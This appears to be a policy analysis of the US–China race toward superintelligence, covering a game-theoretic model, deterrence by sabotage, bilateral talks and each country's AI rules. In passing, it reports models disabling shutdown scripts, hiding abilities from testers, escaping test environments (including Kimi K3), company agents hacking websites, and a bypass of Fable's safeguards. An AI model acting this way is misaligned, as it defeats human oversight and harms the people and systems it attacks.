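With the mildest beliefs, each state sees a 1 in 25 chance of catastrophe but races anyway, because racing gives it a better payoff whatever the other does. Both get −4, although each would have got 5 if both had restrained themselves.

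At risks of 10% and 15%, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above 40%. At 5% and 8%, it would need to be about 93% sure. A government that sees more risk therefore needs less confidence that its rival will hold back, but it still needs some.

At 10% and 25%, a government does better to restrain itself even if its rival does not. Its result is still very bad, at −19, but joining the race would be worse. It would gain 24 points if it persuaded the rival to restrain too, so it has good reason to share its evidence.

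If its rival is racing, a government is better off staying out only if its own entry would add enough danger, about nine percentage points when *p* is 10%. A government could put *p* at 50% and *q* at 54% and still race, because its expected payoff would be −54 if it raced and −55 if it stayed out. Officials who think the other side will probably destroy the world anyway have little reason to stay out.

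Both governments also have to be convinced. If one puts the risks at 10% and 15% and the other at 2% and 4%, the less worried state will race, and the more worried one will then race too. As with Tsebelis's veto players, the outcome depends on the least convinced participant.

### What the game leaves out

The payoffs are invented, and the case for restraining alone is sensitive to the payoff for losing the race. With *p* at 10% and *q* at 25%, the case holds only if that payoff is no worse than about −17. A government that considers defeat a fifth as bad as catastrophe would race if its rival did. Officials who agree about the danger from AI can therefore disagree about what to do if they differ on how bad it would be to live under the winner.

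The two states are equal in the game, but a real race may have a leader. Suppose one state has an 80% chance of winning if both race and nothing goes wrong. If the risk of disaster is 10% when one state races and 25% when both do, racing against a racing rival is worth −20.5 to the leader and −29.5 to the follower. Restraint while the rival races is worth −19 to either state, so the leader does only slightly better by restraining than by racing.

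Real governments can also change course when they see what a rival is doing, so they can make conditional promises. They can slow down without stopping, or use part of a lead to work on safety. The game also treats each state as a single player, but companies do most of the racing and, as Allison pointed out, different parts of a government may want different things.

### A race that defeats itself

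People who argue for a race usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that states understand the stakes and put their own survival first. They conclude that, under these assumptions, a race would be extremely dangerous for everyone in it.

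One danger is war. If the United States were about to gain the power to disarm China's nuclear forces, China would have a reason to attack American data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict small. The American AI project would be hard to keep secret because it would use so many chips, so much electricity and so many people. China could catch up if its spies stole the model, but an attack would look more attractive if they couldn't get in. China might hold off if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

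Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they think it is more likely if the military assumption is true. Superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage only if capabilities jumped suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene to stop it. A sudden jump would also leave developers the least time to work out how to control the system. In the game, the belief that makes the prize so large should therefore also raise *p* and *q*.

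They also doubt that victory would be worth as much as its advocates suppose. The few people controlling a system that could defeat any foreign army could also dominate their own country, so a democracy that won the race might stop being a democracy. In the game, if winning were worth 7 instead of 10, even the state that put *p* at 2% would choose restraint as long as its rival did.

Katzke and Futerman call the resulting situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers joint restraint to anything else but will race if the other does. The game at 10% and 15% is also a trust dilemma. (Their payoff table, read in the usual order, gives the higher reward to a state that restrains alone, which would make restraint better in every case, but their text makes clear that they mean the opposite.) States could escape the dilemma by verifying each other's compliance with an agreement.

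They concede that fear of extinction alone wouldn't stop a race. In their example, American officials see a 10% chance that their own system would escape control and a 20% chance that China would build one if they didn't. The officials count a Chinese victory as just as bad as extinction, so they go ahead. The comparison leaves out the chance that China would build a system even while the United States was racing. If that added more than ten percentage points to the risk of racing, the officials should hold back. Not everyone would count the two outcomes as equal. The physicist Arthur Compton said of the first atomic bomb test that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

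The argument is good against people who want a crash programme to build superintelligence. As Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, it doesn't apply to someone who only wants the United States to keep a general lead in technology. They think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That is doubtful, because companies can train the models they sell and work towards superintelligence in the same data centres. If inspectors can't tell the two apart, governments will find it much harder to get the assurance they need.

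### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect states to consider attacking each other's AI projects, but they hope the threat will keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state threatens its rivals whether it loses control of a superintelligence or succeeds in controlling one, so rivals will sabotage any project that seems close to either result. They could disrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. No great power would try for dominance, because each would expect its rivals to respond this way. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already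 in this position.

Deterrence of this kind could work on a government that hardly worries about catastrophe. In the game at *p* = 2%, racing against a restrained rival is worth 7.8 and restraining is worth 5. Suppose the rival can wreck the project before it succeeds or does any harm, leaving both states with 0. Racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds

1 − 5 ÷ 7.8 ≈ 36%.

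This calculation assumes that sabotage never starts a war, but Katzke and Futerman fear that it would. Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat to answer an attack that everyone would notice. Here a government would have to judge from outside whether a training run was meant for a better office assistant or for military dominance, and it might be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the arrangement would need care, and suggest that states build data centres far from cities, let others see some of what happens inside them, and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

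Besides deterrence, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and that they compete by adopting AI weapons and making chips at home, since so many chips now come from Taiwan. Keeping chips from terrorists should appeal to both rivals, whoever is ahead. Competing will be harder to combine with deterrence, because a rival that sees new chip factories and AI weapons may take them for a bid for dominance.

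Wang seems to have grown more worried. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes an essay he published on 22 November 2026, in which he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times as capable as they are. He urged researchers to leave the "default path".

### The case for staying ahead

Trump administration officials take the opposing view. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said on 20 November that the United States was ahead in the race and "must stay ahead". He called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was "for our labs to continue at the frontier". President Trump told reporters the same day that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman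 quote, wrote in 2024 that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

Bessent has a point about defence. If criminals or foreign agents are using Chinese models to break into American computers, a halt to American development wouldn't stop them, and defenders would want the best tools available. But he was wrong to claim that every AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI, an American company, has acknowledged that its own agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Staying at the frontier helps the US defend against attacks that use Chinese models, but it also adds to the danger from American ones.

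The risk of slowing down also depends on the size of the lead. Trump says the United States is leading "by a lot". If he is right, it could slow down for some months and still be ahead of China. A government that claims a large lead can't consistently argue that it has no time to slow down. A pause is riskier if the lead is actually small, or if spies can steal a finished model.

Rivalry is also a much better argument against some measures than others. An order to stop training directly slows a developer down. A duty to report dangerous tests slows it very little, and better security for model weights protects a lead. A convinced government could therefore require a good deal from its own developers without waiting for China to act, and rivalry would not excuse doing nothing at all.

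Restrictions on chip exports are an attempt to win the race without relying on trust, since a rival with too few chips can't move as fast. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent describes as second-tier. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including those on computing power that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The restrictions may give the United States time to be careful, but Beijing sees them as part of the race, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

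### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risk even as they compete. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese foreign ministry calls it the China–US AI Dialogue. The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

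American officials set limits from the start. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but said nobody should have illusions about their differences. He didn't say whether the incident channel was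 working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

A working channel could be useful even to governments that intend to keep racing. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power grid without being told to. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how Washington could convince Beijing that it wasn't. A phone call alone wouldn't prove anything, but it might prevent a military response if both sides had already agreed on what evidence to share.

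Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the meeting brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that "AI remains under human control", according to a report by China's state news agency quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

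The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Neither government put this in a written statement, VOA reports. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech-language report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The rule Bessent described could require a commander to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

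Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, because super intelligence "may be too super". This was a change from September, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

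Neither government commits to slowing frontier AI development in any of these accounts. Neither has promised to limit training runs or to let the other verify what its companies are doing. The agreements count only as statements on the ladder of action. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks confidence in the American lead makes Trump more willing to talk, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

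The exchange of testing methods may matter more than the guardrails. Two governments that run the same tests and see the same failures are more likely to reach similar estimates of *p* and *q*, and a race is hard to avoid while one of them thinks the danger is small. Shared tests can convince both governments of the danger, but they won't show either one whether the other has stopped training.

It isn't clear that the American government is convinced of AI risk, so the talks don't show that rivalry has stopped a convinced government from acting. At the Shenzhen summit Trump called AI "almost completely good", though he added that people had to watch it. A president who believes that would want to develop AI quickly regardless of what China did. His officials' talk of staying ahead could mean that they fear China more than they fear AI, but it could equally mean that they don't fear AI much.

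Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump said about two weeks beforehand that Xi would attend, according to AiF's Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

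## China: official concern and binding rules

China's record is the main current test of the technocratic argument. One of the argument's premises, that most senior Chinese leaders are engineers, is out of date. Only three of the seven men the Communist Party appointed to its Politburo Standing Committee in 2022, including Xi Jinping, have first degrees in engineering. The other premises are sounder. Experts advise the leadership closely, no opposition party can block a rule, and companies obey their regulators.

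### Warnings and official statements

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese concern about AI risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. In 2025 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many such statements. MIRI wants an international agreement on AI and chose quotations that suggest China would join one, so the collection doesn't show how common these views are.

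An expert committee under China's science ministry addressed human control of AI as early as September 2021, when it issued ethical norms saying that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time. The norms were advisory, with no penalty for ignoring them. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee passed a long resolution on reform that called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage on public safety that also covered food, drugs and biological hazards. Such a resolution commits ministries to work on a subject but doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

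In September 2024, the standards committee TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 is under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet and AI. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the committee thought future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

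*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines version 2.0, which came out a year later and is also not binding. It covers nearly thirty risks, including the risk that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The committee recommended that developers leave sensitive material on such weapons out of their training data and build in "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

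Sheehan and Singer considered whether the framework was just diplomacy, as Lao Mein had said of an earlier guideline, and concluded that it was written mainly for Chinese readers. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and the first version had already led to technical standards in China.

In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). MIRI also quotes him as wanting to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Officials treat a speech by Xi as an instruction, but it isn't a law that binds companies. He devoted more of the speech to AI as a source of economic growth, and said that China's core AI industries were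 worth at least a trillion yuan, or about $140 billion.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. It notes that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and raises the question of whether AI development will outrun human control. It describes unnamed models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of test environments into real systems. It calls for research into common rules for catastrophic risk, but also describes innovation and development as the "first priority". China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) quotes Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, as saying that version 3.0 isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

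China's government therefore meets two of the tests of conviction, since its leader and its official experts both describe loss of control as a serious danger. It doesn't clearly rank that danger above other goals, which is the hardest test.

### What companies must already do

China has no general AI law, as Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence Comparative Guide* pointed out in 2025, but it has binding rules for particular services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) enforces them with other ministries and can order a company to correct or suspend a service.

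| Binding rule | In force | Main duty | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File details of influential algorithms | What people see online |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Label and control artificial images, voices and text | Deception |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register influential public services | Political and social content |
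| Labelling | September 2025 | Add visible and hidden labels to AI-generated material | Deception |
| Human-like interaction | July 2026 | Carry out security assessments and file algorithms | Users' dependence on AI companions |

The generative AI rules are the most important for chatbots. Providers must keep out content that is violent, discriminatory or false, or that could undermine the state or its socialist values. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out how to check compliance. According to 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, a Russian-language summary of a Wall Street Journal report, at least 96% of the training data a company examines must be "safe", and the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the test questions designed to provoke forbidden answers. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would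 have trouble registering its service.

These percentages suit censorship better than they would suit preventing a catastrophe. If the test has 1,000 questions that a chatbot should refuse, it can answer 50 of them and still pass. Fifty rude remarks about the Party would embarrass a company, but censors could delete them afterwards. Regulators removed about 960,000 items of illegal or harmful content in three months, according to 24.KG. Even one working recipe for a pathogen would be too many, because deleting it would not stop someone who had already read it from using it.

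The rules also begin to apply to a model too late, because they cover services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal use. A laboratory could train a model capable of copying itself to other computers, then use it for months on its own projects without having to register it.

The rules on human-like interaction cover AI companions and other systems that imitate a personality. Five departments issued them in April 2026, and People's Daily's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that they require security assessments and algorithm filings. A draft from December 2025 dealt largely with emotional harm. It would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to bring in a human when a user talked of suicide. These are sensible protections for lonely people and children, but they have little to do with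 loss of control.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that China's main motive for its binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content. By 2023 China had imposed reporting duties and something like a licence, but these covered speech rather than dangerous capabilities.

### Rules for agents and exports

In May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The three agencies list "operational loss of control" among the risks, and ask developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that fields such as health care and public safety will have mandatory standards, registration with the government and product recalls. Companies in low-risk fields will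 regulate themselves.

The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that officials have begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first in the world. If the final version covers agents that developers use internally, it could be China's first binding measure aimed at loss of control. A version limited to products on sale would leave out the systems that would probably be the first to show dangerous abilities.

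The Ministry of Commerce issued the first binding measure on frontier models themselves. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would require a licence to export the core technology of any model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. The licence requirement was still a proposal, but exporters had to register such transfers from the day of the announcement.

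The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a developer would need

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10²⁵) = 5

times as much computing to reach the first threshold. Four Chinese models had already passed the second. Regulators who relied on computing alone would have caught nobody, because Chinese companies are short of advanced chips and design large models that use only part of themselves for each task.

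China's draft export controls would ban some exports outright, including AI that is highly successful at escaping from test environments or copying itself, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. A ministry spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) said that one aim was to "ensure that AI remains under human control". But the ban would not stop a Chinese company from building a self-copying system and running it in China. The controls would also protect trade secrets and give China bargaining power, and in ChinaTalk's view, the part on frontier models is mainly about intellectual property.

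China has been preparing a general AI law since 2023, when the State Council, its cabinet, announced that it would work on a draft. In May 2026 a vice minister of justice listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the planning commission promised faster legislation and safety standards covering a model's whole life. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report of his remarks, says companies would have a transition period to reduce the burden.

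Three days later the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most of China's laws, ended a session without adopting one on AI. People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the committee passed laws on corruption and on activities in Antarctica, and ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The bills in Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) did not include an AI law either. The committee usually meets every two months, so its next regular opportunity was at the end of December. China's political system has few veto points, but after more than three years of work it still had not passed a law that its leaders say they want, perhaps because ministries disagree or because nobody wants to slow the industry down.

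### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people about it, describe it as a network of existing institutions rather than a new agency. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Tsinghua supplies its address and telephone number. Its leaders include Yao, former diplomat Fu Ying and State Council adviser Xue Lan.

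CnAISDA represents China in talks with foreign institutes and advises the government. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would take on domestic regulatory work, such as demanding information from companies, inspecting them or punishing them. It doesn't test frontier models itself, although several of its members do. Some of them check whether a model would help somebody make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. If a member found a dangerous model, the association would have no power to stop its release.

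Singer and colleagues think the government probably supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a place in international discussions. But the association gives people worried about catastrophe a recognised platform and better access to officials. Academics in China often bring ideas to the leadership, so the association's members may matter more as advisers than the association does as an institution. One member, a centre for industrial development with little background in AI safety, may be there to argue for growth.

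### A state that can act quickly

The favourable reading of this record starts with how quickly China regulated generative AI. Its rules were in force by 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while American agencies usually take several years over a rule. The first draft appeared in April 2023, and DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) notes that officials revised it significantly before the final version took effect.

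The government can also enforce an unwelcome decision. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese officials reviewed the deal on security grounds and had it reversed. A government that can undo a sale to one of the world's richest companies could presumably stop a training run inside China, if it knew about the run and wanted to stop it.

On this view, China's advisory documents are an early stage of regulation. Within four months of releasing its first framework, TC260 published a plan for turning it into standards, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within about a year. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn version 2.0 of the framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would with a similar document. The CAC already has a register of AI services, relations with every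 large developer and the power to suspend a product, so it could add tests for dangerous capabilities without building a new institution.

The Party's wish to stay in power may push it the same way, since Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 reflects a fear that AI could escape the Party's control.

This reading is weakest on testing. The CAC has years of practice at identifying forbidden political statements, but Sheehan and Singer judge that China's testing for frontier risks lags behind America's. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, yet version 2.0 offers little on these models beyond a call for better assessment. The 2023 revisions also show that officials will soften a rule to help the industry. The April draft would have held companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, while the final version called for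 effective steps to improve that data.

### Drexel and Kelley's argument

On the unfavourable reading, China's political system makes an AI disaster more likely. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, begin with Chernobyl, a disaster at a civilian power station that happened while the superpowers were watching each other's missiles. They fear something similar with AI in China, where officials suppress bad news and haste has "invited disaster" before. The one-child policy shows how long such a government can persist in a mistake, but three other cases test the argument more directly.

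SARS, a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. Officials there kept a medical report on it secret and discouraged newspapers from covering it. In early April 2003 the health minister said that the disease was under control and that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told foreign journalists that he knew of about 60 in a single hospital. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official total rose from 37 cases to 339. Workers then built a 1,000-bed hospital in about a week. The outbreak was over by July, after killing 774 people worldwide.

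The case supports Drexel and Kelley's point about concealment, which let the virus spread for about five months. It also shows how forcefully the government could respond once the concealment ended. Afterwards the government built an electronic system so that hospitals could report infections directly to Beijing. This solved the technical problem, but local officials still had reasons to hide bad news, and when Covid-19 appeared, officials in Wuhan kept early cases out of the system.

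On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment, which then showed the track as clear. Workers buried part of the wreckage within a day, and propaganda officials told journalists not to investigate. Users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, were furious, and the authorities dug the wreckage up again. In December a government inquiry blamed serious design flaws in the signals and careless approval of the equipment, and recommended punishing 54 people.

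The Wenzhou crash fits the charge of haste, since the railway ministry had expanded the network very quickly and approved equipment it hadn't properly checked. But after the crash the government reduced train speeds, stopped approving new lines for a time and didn't restore the old top speed until 2017. The network has since grown several times larger without another crash on that scale. The correction depended on public anger, however, and censors control Chinese social media much more tightly now than in 2011.

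The third case counts against Drexel and Kelley. On 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami struck Fukushima, the State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks on existing ones, although nobody in China had been hurt. It resumed approvals in October 2012, but only for a few coastal sites, and has kept plans for inland plants on hold since. China was in the middle of the world's largest nuclear building programme, so this was a real sacrifice of growth for safety. It was easier than a halt to AI training would be, because state companies owned the plants, construction of most approved reactors continued, and coal could supply the electricity in the meantime.

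These cases suggest that the system corrects itself when leaders get information that their subordinates can't suppress, as they did from a surgeon, angry internet users and a televised foreign disaster. The cases don't show that China has more technological accidents than other countries of its size and income.

For AI, some of that information comes from abroad. In August 2026 a model called Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Foreign researchers can test many Chinese models because they are open-weight, and this makes them much easier to inspect than a Soviet reactor was. But researchers can't test a model that a company hasn't released, and the proposed export controls could reduce what they see. Wang has said that developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. A binding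 duty to report them directly to Beijing, with protection for engineers who do, would address Drexel and Kelley's concern better than another statement of principle.

### Growth targets and local competition

Beijing's targets for the use of AI are much more precise than its targets for safety. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The 2026 guidelines on agents contain both the safety duties and a 70% target for major industries. Officials can't show that they have prevented an accident, but they can easily show that their city has met an adoption target.

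In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find a cycle in Chinese policy since 2017. Leaders relax the rules to favour growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 made them more confident, which would normally lead to tighter rules, but the weak economy gave them a reason to let companies grow. If this account is right, the strictness of China's rules depends heavily on conditions unrelated to how dangerous AI is.

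Competition among local governments adds to the pressure to favor growth. Beijing has encouraged them to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure, and cities compete for AI companies with subsidies and cheap computing. A company registers its chatbot through its province's cyberspace office, which reviews the application before the CAC does. This review works well enough for political slogans, since a provincial official who lets one through risks his career. But dangerous capabilities are harder to detect, and the same official may be reluctant to delay a company his superiors are proud of.

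Local officials had similar incentives during SARS, when they protected their provinces' reputations and economies by saying nothing. Leaders in Beijing may sincerely fear losing control of AI and still not hear about the first signs in time. Fear of falling behind the United States adds to the pressure, although the two governments have begun a dialogue on AI risk.

The draft export controls could speed up what they are meant to restrain, because they exempt technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to release their largest models before the rule becomes final.

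## The United States: warnings, voluntary agreements and proposed laws

China's binding rules mostly cover the output of public chatbots. The United States adopted a binding rule on dangerous models in 2023, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report the training run, the security of the model's weights and safety test results to the Commerce Department. Officials could learn of a dangerous model from these reports, but the order gave them no power to stop one. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Trump did not restore the reporting requirement, although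 the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that some tasks in his own 2026 AI order resemble those in Biden's.

### Executive Order 14409

According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, Trump's officials spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Their attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes officials as spooked, and the White House began to support some safety measures.

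In May the White House considered an order that would let it block unsafe models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, confirmed that the order was under study, according to the Miami Herald. Reportedly, OpenAI liked the idea, while Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reservations. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called it off, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

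On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval. The order's binding instructions are to federal agencies, which must secure their own computers.

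An anonymous source told Axios that some people involved had wanted the testing to be mandatory, and that Sacks had secured both the voluntary framework and the short window (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). This is unusually direct evidence of one man's influence on a safety rule, but it comes from a single source, and Axios adds that Trump himself had not been keen on the earlier version.

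### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the administration required a licence for two frontier models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5, its newly released public model, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

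The two sides disagreed about why the order was issued. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed a few minor flaws which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the facts unclear, and noted that the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic and that the defence secretary had celebrated the order. Some officials may therefore have wanted to punish the company as well as contain a danger.

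The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An "is-informed" letter like this one takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that slow an ordinary rule.

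Both grounds were open to challenge. The export rules cover information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and the letter named no such item. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the letter covered all foreigners. An essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead.

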